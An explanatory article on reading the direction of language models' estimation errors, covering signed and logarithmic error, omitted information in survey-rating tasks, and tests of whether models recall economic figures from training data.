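# What the direction of a language model's errors reveals about missing information and memorised answers

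## What is a signed error, and how can a model arrive at an estimate?

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous collection of text to predict what text comes next. Researchers and companies use these models to estimate numbers from indirect evidence, such as how satisfied a customer was or how many hours a job took. People usually report the size of the errors, but whether the estimates are too high or too low can also be informative. A model that guesses too low on nearly every item probably does so for a consistent reason. Evaluators would like to know whether that reason is missing evidence, and whether a model that had seen the answers in training could have made the same errors.

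In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, for example, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, the comments that baseball fans had written in a post-game survey and asked it to guess the rating from 0 to 10 that each fan had given the day. The model received only the comment, without the team, the final score or any other survey answers. In the paper's opening example, a fan rates her day a 10 but writes about slow concession lines, forty-dollar parking and a defeat, and the model guesses 5.

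This is a proxy-based prediction task, in which a model estimates a quantity it cannot see from evidence that is only related to it. The comment is a proxy for the rating, and may be a poor one. The same holds in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), where the company's model Claude estimated how long software jobs had taken from each ticket's title and description. The developers whose estimates served as a comparison knew the whole codebase.

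The signed error is the estimate minus the true value, with its sign kept. For the baseball fan it is 5 − 10 = −5, an underestimate. Some authors subtract the other way round, which flips every sign, so it is worth checking which order a paper uses. Directional bias is a mean signed error that differs from zero over a set of items. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, applies the same arithmetic to forecasts of yes-or-no events by counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. A forecast of 0.7 has an error of −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it does not. The mean over a small set of items will differ slightly from zero by chance, so Spiro uses a one-sample t-test to check whether it is further from zero than chance would explain.

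Two other summaries are more common. The mean absolute error drops the signs and averages the sizes of the errors. The mean squared error squares each error before averaging, so one large error can count for more than several small ones.

### Two models with the same average miss

Take five invented customers and two invented models.

| Customer | True rating | Model A's estimate | Model A's error | Model B's estimate | Model B's error |
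|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | −1 | 9 | −1 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | +2 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | +2 | 3 | −2 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | −1 | 8 | −1 |

Both models have a mean absolute error of 1.6 points and a mean squared error of 2.8. But Model A misses in both directions and its errors add up to zero, while Model B underestimates every time and has a mean signed error of −1.6.

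An identity connects these numbers:

mean squared error = (mean signed error)² + variance of the errors

The variance is the average squared distance of the errors from their mean. The identity follows from writing each error as the mean error plus a deviation from it. Squaring this sum gives the squared mean, the squared deviation, and a cross term equal to twice the mean times the deviation. The deviations add up to zero, so the cross term averages to zero over the items.

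The identity gives 0² + 2.8 = 2.8 for Model A and (−1.6)² + 0.24 = 2.8 for Model B. A constant shift accounts for 2.56 of Model B's 2.8, so adding 1.6 to each of its estimates would reduce its mean squared error to 0.24. Adding a constant to Model A's estimates would not reduce its mean squared error, because its mean error is already zero.

*Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) splits the variance further into two parts, one due to a difference in spread between the estimates and the true values, and the other due to imperfect correlation between them. Model B's estimates correlate with the true ratings at 0.99, compared with 0.38 for Model A. Model B puts the customers in exactly the right order, with nearly the right gaps between their ratings, but its estimates are all too low.

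Squaring removes the sign, however, so someone who knew only that Model B's squared mean error was 2.56 could not tell an underestimate from an overestimate. *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026), which deals with predicted probabilities, advises also reporting the signed value when direction matters. For the baseball comments, Hong and colleagues reported both a mean absolute error of 1.29 and a mean signed error of −0.96.

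### Quantities of very different sizes

Subtraction works for ratings because every rating lies between 0 and 10, but it works badly for the length of jobs. If a model's estimates for a ten-minute job and a hundred-hour job are both twice the true length, the errors are ten minutes and a hundred hours, so the average error depends almost entirely on the long job.

Percentages look like the obvious repair, but they treat the two directions unequally. An estimate of a positive quantity can never be more than 100 per cent too low, while it can be any amount too high. If the truth is 10, an estimate of 1 is off by −90 per cent and an estimate of 100 by +900 per cent, although each is wrong by a factor of ten. Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, showed that people who choose between prediction methods by their average absolute percentage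 error therefore end up systematically choosing methods that predict too low. He proposed the logarithm of the estimate divided by the truth:

logarithmic error = log₁₀(estimate / truth)

On this scale, the estimates of 1 and 100 have errors of −1 and +1. An estimate that is double the true value has an error of about +0.30, and one that is half the true value has an error of about −0.30, whatever the size of the job. The scale suits results that are already stated as ratios. For example, in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a note from METR, which evaluates AI systems, a model's estimates of job length were on average within a factor of two to three of human estimates.

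Some tasks almost require measuring errors in orders of magnitude. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 models Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that can only be estimated roughly. The true answers ranged from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰. The median miss was 1.86 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 70, and the largest was 142 orders of magnitude. One miss that large can shift the mean a lot, so it helps to look at the median too. *Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory report on radiation-belt models, recommends the median logarithmic error as the measure of bias.

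*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares predicted with actual completions of academic programmes using the logarithm of their ratio. That logarithm is undefined when either number is zero, and the actual count was zero in 209 of 608 cases, so the analysis adds one to both numbers before dividing.

The direction of the average error can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a model estimates a one-hour job at three hours and a hundred-hour job at eighty. In hours, the errors are +2 and −20, with a mean of −9, so the model underestimates on average. In base-10 logarithms, the errors are about +0.48 and −0.10, with a mean of +0.19, so it overestimates on average. Both results are correct because the first concerns total hours and the second concerns the typical ratio of estimated to actual time. An evaluator has to decide which of these the question is about before interpreting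 the sign.

The identity for squared error also holds on the logarithmic scale, and Fortuna and Bertalanič used a finer version of it. Their models answered each question about 350 times, so they could separate the error that recurs whenever a model answers the same question from the error that varies between attempts. The recurring part made up a median of about 91 per cent of the variance, so averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7 per cent. The sign of a miss on a given question is therefore mostly stable, and it makes sense to look for its cause. Repeating the question does not identify that cause, because, as Fortuna and Bertalanič point out, similar training text, peculiarities of the questions and mistakes in the answer key could all make an error recur.

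### Three routes to a number

A language model produces a number in the same way as it produces a word. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) describe this process in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* as a very large relative of logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements. The model turns its input text into thousands of internal features, weighs them, and computes a probability for every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. The output is a likely continuation, which may not be true. The model can arrive at a number such as "7" in at least three ways, and the output looks the same in each case.

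A model can arrive at an estimate by **recall**, which means it produces the value because the value was in its training data. This could happen with a customer's star rating that is printed beside the review on a public website. Economic statistics are certainly recalled in this way, as *The Memorization Problem* (2025) documents that GPT-4o could state past unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses "memorization" only for near-exact reproduction of a sequence of tokens, but a number recalled from training data can also be rounded or slightly wrong.

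One route is **inference from the evidence**, in which the model uses only what the comment contains. Complaints about queues and parking suggest a lower rating, and praise for the seats suggests a higher one. Fang and colleagues warn that even the best models will struggle when a text contains little information about what a researcher wants to measure, and that the data then limit performance.

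When a model has little information, it may give the number that usually fits questions of that kind. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) reports that GPT-4o favoured 0.1 when asked to express its uncertainty about a correlation as a standard deviation, even when the question came without any context. The paper suggests that the model assumes a fixed sample size, since the standard deviation of a correlation is roughly 0.1 with 100 observations. Similarly, a model asked to estimate a customer's rating from a blank comment card might answer 7 or 8, because customers often give ratings close to those.

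One answer can mix these routes. In the simplest mixture, the estimate is a weighted average. If the typical rating is 8, the comment alone suggests 4, and the typical value gets a quarter of the weight, the model answers 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5. Models do seem to do something like this. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) tested how models predict scientific measurements from a few worked examples and the names of the variables, which call up general knowledge from training. Four of five models combined the two sources in a way consistent with Bayesian updating, the rule in probability theory for revising a prior belief given new data, and the predictions depended heavily on prior knowledge when there were few examples. A half-remembered answer could presumably be part of a mixture too, moving the estimate part of the way towards the truth.

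### Training data, cutoffs and leakage

A model can recall an answer only if the answer was in its training data. That data consists of the general text from which the model first learned to predict words and the material its developer later used to tune it to follow instructions and behave well. Companies often keep the contents secret, but they may publish a training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered the data. *The Memorization Problem* gives October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o, so that version could have stored the unemployment rate for June 2022 but not the rate for June 2024.

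Leakage occurs when information about the true answers enters a model's training data, so that a test score overstates the model's skill. Suppose a researcher wants to know how well the short description of a bill in the United States Congress predicts whether the bill will pass the chamber where it was introduced. She gives a model the descriptions of old bills and asks whether each one passed. If the training data included those bills and reports of the votes, the model may be recalling the outcomes rather than predicting them, and its score is little evidence of how well it would predict the outcomes of future bills.

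Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, use bills of this kind as a running example. They define leakage as overlap between the text in the training data and the text in the researcher's sample, and prove that a model's average error on the sample measures its performance on fresh cases only if there is no such overlap. They advise using models with documented training data or a documented date after which nobody updated them, and testing on material from after that date. A clean item is one whose answer cannot have been in the training data.

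Leakage makes it possible, but not certain, that a model will recall an answer. The answer may have appeared only once among trillions of words of training data and left nothing the model can use, or the model may have retained it and still base its estimate on the comment it is given. This is why evaluators who cannot inspect the training data are tempted to look at the errors instead.

The simplest way to infer causes from errors is to expect recalled answers to scatter closely around the truth, with small misses on both sides, and estimates with an omitted signal to miss mainly on one side. An omitted signal is something that affects the true value but is absent from the evidence or unused by the model. If the baseball fans' loyalty to their team raises their ratings but never appears in their comments, the estimates should come out too low. An evaluator who found Model B's errors would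 then conclude that something was missing from the evidence and that the model had not simply recalled the ratings. Spiro relies on a version of the claim about recalled answers when he writes that leakage inflates accuracy but does not create systematic directional bias.

The expectation about recall assumes that the model stored the right value and reproduces it accurately, and the expectation about omitted signals assumes that the missing signals shift the true values mostly in the same direction.

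## Why would missing information push errors in one direction?

Missing information makes estimates less accurate, but it makes them too low or too high on average only if the estimator also fails to allow for what is usually missing.

To see why, split the true value into two parts. Let S be the part that the evidence shows and M the part that it leaves out:

truth = S + M

If the true value is S + M, an estimator that reports only S makes an error of S − (S + M) = −M. If M is positive for every item, every estimate is too low, and the mean signed error is minus the average of M. If M is positive for some items and negative for others, some estimates are too low and others too high, so the errors may cancel out.

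A better estimator adds the average value of M among items with the same visible part S, written E[M | S]. Its error is E[M | S] − M, which averages to zero among items with the same S, so the estimator has no directional bias. Because M varies from item to item, its estimates are still too high for some items and too low for others. Both estimators lack exactly the same information. A one-sided error can therefore reveal an omission that the estimator did not correct for, but an estimator can lack a great deal of information without having a one-sided error.

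### A job with two stages missing

Suppose a job has five stages that take 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 hours, or 100 hours in total. A transcript shows only three of the stages, and a model adds up their hours. If the transcript shows the three longest stages, the model answers 80 and its error is −20. If it shows the three shortest, the model answers 35 and its error is −65. All ten possible sets of three stages add up to less than 100 hours, and their average total is 60.

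If the model has learned from similar jobs that transcripts typically leave out 40 per cent of the work, it can correct for this by dividing its sum by 0.6. The three longest stages now give an estimate of 133 hours and the three shortest give 58. Over the ten possible selections, five estimates are too high, four are too low and one is exactly right, and the errors average zero. Their average size, ignoring direction, falls from 40 hours to 20, but not to zero, because the model still lacks the lengths of the missing stages. Dividing by 0.6 is cruder than adding E[M | S], since it overshoots when the transcript shows the long stages.

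A statistical model trained on the true answers learns this kind of allowance automatically. In *Do We Really Even Need Data?*, Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025) simulated an outcome that was the sum of ten independent inputs, each with an average of zero and a variance of one, plus noise of the same size. One of the predictors they trained received only two of the inputs. The best prediction from two inputs is their sum, because the other eight contribute nothing on average. That prediction has a variance of 2, while the outcome has a variance of 11. The predictor's errors are therefore large and its predictions are much too close together, but they are not biased up or down. If the eight hidden inputs had averaged 5 each, a predictor trained on true outcomes would have learned to add 40.

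Nobody trains a general-purpose language model on the particular ratings or job lengths that an evaluator wants it to guess. The model may lean towards the ratings that customers usually give, but nothing guarantees that it will, or that it will lean by the right amount.

### When people write down some things more than others

Good and bad moments push a rating in opposite directions, so it is not obvious why the missing ones should be mostly good. One possible reason is that people are more likely to mention some things than others.

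A baseball fan might have eight pleasant moments and two annoying ones at a game, then write about both annoyances but only one of the pleasures. If each pleasure counts as +1 and each annoyance as −1, the day totals +6 and the comment totals −1, so the missing part is +7. Scaling up the comment's total to account for the missing moments makes the estimate worse, because the comment covers three of the ten moments and −1 divided by 0.3 is about −3.3. The model can correct the estimate only if it has learned that fans like this one mention every annoyance but only one pleasure in eight. It could then count the pleasure eight times, which gives 8 − 2 = 6.

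Hong and colleagues think something like this happened in the baseball surveys. In their account, a written answer describes incidents that were vivid or worth reporting, while the rating sums up the whole day, including things nobody thinks to mention, such as a comfortable seat or years of loyalty to the team. They take this partly from the psychologist Norbert Schwarz, who studied how a question's format changes what people retrieve from memory. The survey asked for the rating first, then quoted the number back to the fan and asked for the reason. Each fan gave the two answers moments apart, so fading memories are unlikely to explain the difference between them.

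Selective writing can also push estimates up. People who talk to a support agent are often polite even when they are unhappy. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, had GPT-5.4 estimate satisfaction from 1 to 5 in 70,450 support conversations at a fundraising platform, of which customers had rated 3,911. One customer, whose donation had gone through twice, stayed courteous throughout. The model predicted a 4, but the customer gave a 1 and called the experience "a definite run around". The model identified only 31 per cent of the conversations that customers had rated 3 or lower. Even so, customers gave an average of about 4.2 where the model predicted a 4, so such cases did not dominate the average.

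Missing information can make some estimates too high and others too low, so the errors cancel out in the mean. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, gave GPT-4.1 support conversations from a consumer-goods company and compared its estimates with the ratings customers left in the chat. The mean signed error was within a hundredth of a point of zero, but 83 estimates missed by two points or more on the five-point scale, 39 of them too high and 44 too low. The overestimates came mostly from conversations in which the automated assistant sounded polished but had not finished the customer's task. For example, one customer asked where to buy a 1.8 kg pack and the assistant kept offering guidance. The model predicted a rating of 4, but the customer gave a 1. Most of the underestimates came from conversations that ended with the problem unsolved, where the customer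 was apparently rating how well the company had handled the request.

### The baseball surveys

*The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of a one-sided error. It follows up an earlier paper by the same authors on the same surveys, and covers 9,961 fans who attended games of five Major League Baseball teams between March and June 2025. All three authors work for Dimension Labs and ran the models on the company's own annotation platform.

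The researchers compared two prompts. The baseline prompt asked only for the rating the fan would give. The customised prompt told the model to give priority to any overall verdict in the comment, to weigh positives against negatives if there was none, and not to lower the rating too much for a minor complaint in an otherwise strongly positive comment. It also asked for a written rationale, which could not have influenced the rating because the model wrote it afterwards. The researchers ran the customised prompt on three OpenAI models and the baseline prompt on only one of them.

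| Prompt | Model | Exact match | Within one point | Mean absolute error | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | GPT-4.1 | 36% | 67% | 1.29 | −0.96 |
| Customised | GPT-4.1 | 39% | 69% | 1.22 | −0.83 |
| Customised | GPT-4.1-mini | 20% | 61% | 1.51 | −1.18 |
| Customised | GPT-5.2 | 32% | 67% | 1.38 | −1.09 |

All four combinations gave estimates that were too low on average. The best one missed by two points or more about 3,000 times, and 86 per cent of those misses were underestimates. The share of underestimates rose with the size of the miss, from 78 per cent of two-point misses to 96 per cent of misses of five points or more. In one typical case, a fan wrote that the game was exciting and the team had won, but that a vendor had been very unpleasant. The fan gave an 8, but the model predicted a 4.

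The researchers also sorted the comments by whether they contained words from a list of positive terms, a list of negative terms, both or neither.

| Words in the comment | Comments | Within one point, baseline prompt | Within one point, customised prompt | Mean absolute error, customised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 4,239 | 83% | 86% | 0.69 |
| Both | 767 | 68% | 68% | 1.20 |
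| Neither | 4,189 | 55% | 58% | 1.58 |
| Negative only | 801 | 42% | 44% | 2.06 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy differs by 42 percentage points between positive and negative comments, but by only about two points between the prompts. Hong and colleagues conclude that the comment limits how accurate a prediction can be, and that prompts and models matter only below that limit. But part of the gap probably comes from the ratings. Fans who write only positive things mostly give a 9 or 10, so a model that guesses 9 for all of them will nearly always be within a point.

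Fans may over-report complaints, even though the table shows that 8 per cent of comments had only negative words and five times as many had only positive words. Most fans had a good day, so positive comments could outnumber negative ones even if fans over-reported complaints. A complaint such as "we waited forty minutes for a hot dog" may also contain no word on a list of negative terms. Comments that mentioned lines or waiting did produce more large misses, 39 per cent against 29 per cent for other comments. But nobody measured how many good and bad moments fans had and left out, so it remains a plausible guess that they over-report complaints.

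### Can the error be split into a reading bias and missing information?

Hong and colleagues divide the gap between the two scores into two parts. One is a bias towards giving complaints too much weight, which a better prompt can correct. The other comes from information missing from the comment, such as how much the unpleasant vendor mattered to that particular fan, which no prompt can supply. Potteiger, in *Self-coded data should be a tier above gold*, an article on the company's website, treats the direction of the errors as the main evidence for the second part. He writes that random error "looks like a cloud", while these errors look "like a vector". The article also recommends using the gap as an early warning about customers who seem happy, so the company has a commercial interest in the gap being informative.

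The distinction is sensible, but the mean error does not measure the missing information. As the example of the five stages shows, a model can lack information and still have a mean error of zero. In the earlier paper, Hong and colleagues reported that fans for whom the model predicted a 6 had given 7.4 on average. They recommended replacing each predicted score with the average rating fans gave at that score before changing the prompt. This would remove the mean error in that sample without adding any information to the comments, but it could not distinguish between two fans who wrote similar comments and gave a 6 and a 9. The missing information causes this remaining scatter, which limits accuracy.

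GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.2 read the same comments with the same prompt, so they all lacked the same information. Their mean errors still ranged from −0.83 to −1.18, so about a third of a point depended on the model. The rest could come from missing information that none of the models allowed for, or from a tendency they share, which would not be surprising since all three come from the same company.

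The evidence that the customised prompt corrected a reading bias is also weaker than it looks. An instruction not to over-penalise complaints in positive comments should help most when a comment contains both praise and complaints. But the share of estimates within one point stayed at 68 per cent for those comments and rose by three percentage points for comments with only positive words. Few comments contained both kinds of words, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed.

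The prompts also differed in a way the paper does not discuss. The baseline prompt told the model to use only evidence in the fan's text, and the customised prompt dropped that instruction. A model following the instruction literally would estimate S alone. Without it, the model was freer to use general patterns in how people rate a day out, which would raise its estimates even if it interpreted the complaints the same way. The improvement in the mean error, from −0.96 to −0.83, could have come from either change.

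### Other explanations for the low estimates

**Negativity learned from reviews.** Complaints in online reviews usually come with low ratings, so a model trained on many reviews might expect a low rating whenever it reads a complaint, even from a fan who had a wonderful day. Hong and colleagues accept this as the likely source of the reading bias they report, and they cite a study of essay scoring as evidence that models tend to be harsh.

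In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) had five models score thousands of student essays and subtracted the human scores from the models' scores. The models were often too strict, but how strict depended on what they were scoring. When Llama-3.1-70B, the most accurate of the five, received only the names of the qualities to score, its mean error on essays by learners of English was −1.04 for grammar and −0.12 for cohesion, on a scale from 1 to 5. On another set of learners' essays, it scored content slightly too high, by 0.18.

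The size of the error also depended on the prompt. When the same model gave each essay by an American school student an overall score from 1 to 6, its mean error was −0.39 with a short prompt and −0.05 with the full scoring guide. Hong and colleagues say the harshness persists across prompts and models, which fits the grammar scores much better than these overall scores.

The human raters and the models judged the same essays. The text did not leave out anything comparable to the pleasant afternoon missing from a complaint about parking, but the models' grammar scores were still a full point too low. A strict standard may be enough to produce a one-sided error. However, human raters often make allowances for a student's age, level or first language, and the researchers did not give the models this information. Kucia and colleagues suggest that its absence might explain some of the strictness,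 which would make the essays another example of an omitted signal, but they did not investigate the cause.

GPT-4.1's mean error on support conversations was almost exactly zero, which is evidence against a general tendency to underestimate satisfaction. But the comparison is loose, because the support study used a five-point scale, different customers and a different prompt, and the model saw both sides of a conversation instead of one person's explanation of a score.

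Fans might rate their experience higher than it deserves, perhaps out of politeness or because they chose to spend money on the day. Hong and colleagues think generosity is unlikely to fully explain the errors, because it should raise all ratings by a similar amount, whereas the errors vary with the type of comment. But generosity cannot raise all ratings equally on a scale that stops at 10, and there is no strong reason to expect every fan to be equally generous.

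Whether a fan's rating is generous or sincere makes little difference to the arithmetic, because the model's task was to predict the number the fan gave. If generosity adds a point to that number but doesn't show in the comment, it is part of M, just like a comfortable seat the fan didn't mention. The distinction matters more when the company decides what to do about the gap, because a generous rating would mean that the model's lower number was closer to how the fan really felt.

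If a fan gives a 10, the top of the scale, any error in the model's estimate must be an underestimate. Even a model that misread comments at random would underestimate these fans' scores on average. About half of the fans gave a 9 or 10, so this effect could be large. For fans who give a 0, any error must be an overestimate.

We can check this using the earlier paper by Hong and colleagues, which reports the mean signed error at every true rating for GPT-4.1 with the baseline prompt.

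| True rating | Fans | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 234 | +1.86 |
| 1 | 185 | +1.34 |
| 2 | 249 | +0.36 |
| 3 | 268 | −0.07 |
| 4 | 267 | −0.77 |
| 5 | 603 | −1.43 |
| 6 | 540 | −1.96 |
| 7 | 1,144 | −1.82 |
| 8 | 1,751 | −1.54 |
| 9 | 1,547 | −1.19 |
| 10 | 3,187 | −0.48 |

When a fan gave a 5, the model could err equally far in either direction, but its guesses were still 1.43 points too low on average. The error was largest for fans who gave a 6, even though the model could have guessed up to four points too high. For fans who gave a 10, the model could not guess too high, but its guesses were only 0.48 points too low on average because it often recognised that the fan was delighted and answered 10.

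The large misses, those of two points or more, support the same conclusion. For fans who gave a 0, 1, 9 or 10, a miss that large can go only one way. With these fans excluded, the counts for the customised prompt on GPT-4.1 imply that about 90 per cent of the large misses were underestimates, slightly more than the 86 per cent for all fans. The limits of the scale therefore add some underestimates at the top and some overestimates at the bottom, but they do not explain why the model guessed too low for fans in the middle. Compression towards the midpoint does not explain this either, because it would leave the estimates for fans who gave a 5 about right.

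### What the fan surveys leave untested

The most direct test would be to give the model some information missing from the comments, such as the result of the game or whether the fan holds a season ticket, and see whether the underestimates shrink. Hong and colleagues did not do this, but they propose checking whether a win or a dramatic finish predicts the size of the gap. They also suggest rewriting comments to emphasise complaints more or less, which would show how strongly the model responds to them.

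They also did not ask people to guess the ratings from the same comments. In the earlier paper, Hong and colleagues say they would expect human readers' guesses to differ from the fans' ratings too, because the comments would mislead them in the same way. If people guessed about a point too low, the error would be less likely to come from a fault peculiar to language models. But if people were right on average, the comments would contain enough for a reader with ordinary knowledge of baseball fans to avoid the bias, and the bias would have to come from how the models used the comments.

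A simpler experiment would be to tell the model that fans in these surveys gave an average rating of 7.68, which doesn't reveal what any particular fan left out. If the mean error still disappeared, the model's estimates had been too low because it was not allowing for what fans usually leave out. The individual errors that remained would then better indicate how much is missing from the comments.

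## What do the errors of a recalled answer look like?

Accurate recall should leave only small errors on both sides of the truth. When recall goes wrong, the answer is often another number from the training data, such as the figure for a neighbouring month or an early version of a statistic that officials later revised. Errors of this kind can all fall on the same side of the truth.

Any of this is hard to see when a model also has a comment or a transcript to work from, because a good estimate could then come from reading or from memory. *The Memorization Problem* proves that accuracy alone is not enough to tell which. Several researchers have therefore asked models for numbers and given them only a date.

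### Questions with only a date

In *NumLeak*, Kotawala (2026) asked models for the monthly return of the American stock market above the return on Treasury bills, a series that the economist Kenneth French publishes online. Each question named the series and a month, such as March 2020, and the models had to answer with only a signed percentage, without web search or documents. These returns have a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points, so a model with no information about a particular month could do little better than guess the average. If returns follow a bell curve, that guess would be within a quarter of a percentage point of the true return about 4 per cent of the time.

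Kotawala scored the answers with four measures. The first two are the mean absolute error and the correlation, which shows whether the answers rise and fall with the true returns. The third counts answers within a quarter of a point of the true return, since a remembered figure should still be that close after rounding. The fourth, "sign accuracy", is the share of months in which the model correctly reported a gain or a loss.

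A model can do well on one of these measures and still get the values wrong. If its answers were always half the true return, its correlation and sign accuracy would be perfect. If it answered "+1" every month, it would often have the right sign, because the market usually rises. When a series barely moves, any sensible guess has a small error. Kotawala points out that unemployment typically changes by about a tenth of a point a month, so getting within a quarter of a point is a much weaker test for that series. Good results on all four measures for a volatile series are much harder to explain without recall.

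Sign accuracy measures whether an estimate has the same sign as the actual return. If the market rose by 5 per cent and the model's estimate was 1 per cent, the sign is right but the estimate is 4 percentage points too low. None of the four measures shows whether a model's estimates were too high or too low on average.

| Model | Correlation with true returns | Within a quarter point | Correct sign of the return |
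|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.99 | 60% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.97 | 35% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.94 | 48% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.57 | 12% | 73% |

Each row covers about 120 answers about months between 1963 and 2022. In a separate run of 40 months, Opus had a mean absolute error of 0.29 points, compared with roughly 3.6 for always guessing the average. A straight line fitted to its answers had a slope of 0.95, meaning the answer rose by 0.95 points for each extra point of true return. Sonnet had a mean absolute error of 0.77 and a slope of 1.01. If the models had mixed a vague memory with a typical return, the slopes would have been well below one.

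The mean absolute error also limits the directional bias, because the mean signed error cannot be larger in size than the mean absolute error. Opus's answers in that run were therefore at most 0.29 points too high or too low on average.

*The Memorization Problem* reports that, for the months from 1990 to September 2023, GPT-4o's mean signed error rounded to 0.00 for both inflation and unemployment, with mean absolute errors of 0.04 and 0.03 points. For the monthly change in American payrolls, its mean absolute error was 0.00 per cent over the last nine years of that period but 66 per cent over the whole period, so exact recall of this series was mostly confined to recent years.

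Some of Kotawala's other tests suggest that Sonnet was retrieving the returns, not working them out. When it answered the same question twice with random sampling on, its answers differed by only 0.06 points on average. When the prompt told it to think step by step, its correlation with the true returns fell from 0.98 to 0.78, and the share of answers within a quarter point fell from 34 to 15 per cent. Sonnet could also state the returns themselves but was no better than chance at saying which of two months had the higher return. A model that had worked out the returns from an understanding of market history would presumably have found the comparison easier.

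A model can beat chance on such tests without having memorised the answers, so chance is not always the right baseline. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models a date and asked whether American economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2 per cent. Their score is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-growth quarter above a randomly chosen low-growth one, so guessing gives 0.5 on average. A small model whose training text ended in 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, which it could not have known about. Its answers must have varied with the date in a way that happened to match the outcomes. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore compared seven modern models with a set of small models, each trained on no text from after the quarter in question, and six of the seven scored clearly higher than the small models.

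### Related series and invented ones

French's library also contains less famous series, such as the difference in returns between small and large companies. Kotawala asked the models about five of these in the same form, and no model came within a quarter point on more than 15 per cent of months for any of them. The market series should not have stood out so much if the models were simply good at producing realistic returns.

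Opus had some recall of these series. Over 120 answers, its estimates for the small-company series had a correlation of 0.75 with the true values. It seems to have retained the rough shape of that series without most of the exact values, so counting only exact hits would miss much of what it had stored.

Kotawala also made up five series, with names like "Gleason-Zeta volatility-conditioned residual factor", and asked eight models for the returns of each. Three Anthropic models declined all 180 questions. Five models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta gave a number 295 times out of 300. So a precise-looking number is not evidence of recall, and whether a model refuses depends partly on how its company trained it.

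GPT-5.4's invented returns looked just like its recalled ones, but the probabilities behind them were different. Kotawala measured how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens, using entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one option. Entropy averaged 0.21 bits for market returns, 0.78 for a series the model knew poorly and 1.14 for the made-up series. The probability was concentrated on one value when the model could recall the return, and spread over many plausible values when it could not. Kotawala could measure this only for GPT-5.4, because Anthropic does not give users these probabilities.

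### Where the training data end

Recall should stop near the training cutoff. Kotawala asked Opus and Sonnet about 14 recent months, from January 2025 to February 2026. Opus gave a number for 8 of them and Sonnet for 3, whereas both had answered nearly every question about earlier months. The answers they gave were close, with mean absolute errors of 0.44 points for Opus and 0.60 for Sonnet. Three answers are too few to judge Sonnet's accuracy well, but the refusals are consistent with a model that answers when it has a stored value and otherwise declines.

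Other models and prompts produce different behaviour. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve Board study, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for quarterly economic statistics and told it to make an estimate if it was unsure. The model's training data ended in April 2024, but it gave estimates up to 2027, which followed a smooth trend. For most of the statistics, its errors roughly doubled over the year before the cutoff, perhaps because few books and papers about that year had appeared yet.

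When a model answers questions about dates after its training cutoff, its errors can become strongly one-sided. In *The Memorization Problem*, GPT-4o gave daily closing values for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Before the cutoff, its mean signed error was +0.12 per cent and its mean absolute error was 0.61 per cent. Afterwards they were −16.78 and 16.87 per cent, so nearly every answer was too low. Share prices rose over those months, and the model was presumably giving values close to the last ones it had learned. When the researchers gave it the previous two days' closing values, the mean signed error returned to zero.

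Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *ChatMacro*. The inflation forecasts they collected from ChatGPT in real time were largely inaccurate and stale, but its forecasts for past dates, made as if the outcome were unknown, looked as good as those from standard methods.

### A model trained on an invented series

Nobody outside the companies knows how often a particular return appeared in the training data of Opus or GPT-5.4. Kotawala therefore ran an experiment with a small open model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and a series of 480 random monthly values that could not have been in the model's original training data. The values had an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 4.5. Kotawala trained copies of the model on texts of equal length in which each month's value appeared 0, 1, 5 or 20 times.

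One test let the model answer freely. The other checked which of five candidate values the model assigned the highest probability for each of 30 months. The candidates were the true value, the same value with its sign reversed, the true value for an adjacent month, a value from another invented series and a random number. Picking at random would be right 20 per cent of the time.

| Times each value appeared | True value ranked first |
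|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 5 | 67% (average of four runs) |
| 20 | 93% |

With 20 appearances, the model also gave the exact value for all 30 months when it answered freely. With 5 appearances, its free answers had almost no correlation with the truth on average, even though it usually ranked the true value first. In the best of the four runs, it ranked the true value first for 29 months but stated it for only 5 months. A model can therefore store a value without producing it when asked, so wrong answers to direct questions do not show that the training data had no effect.

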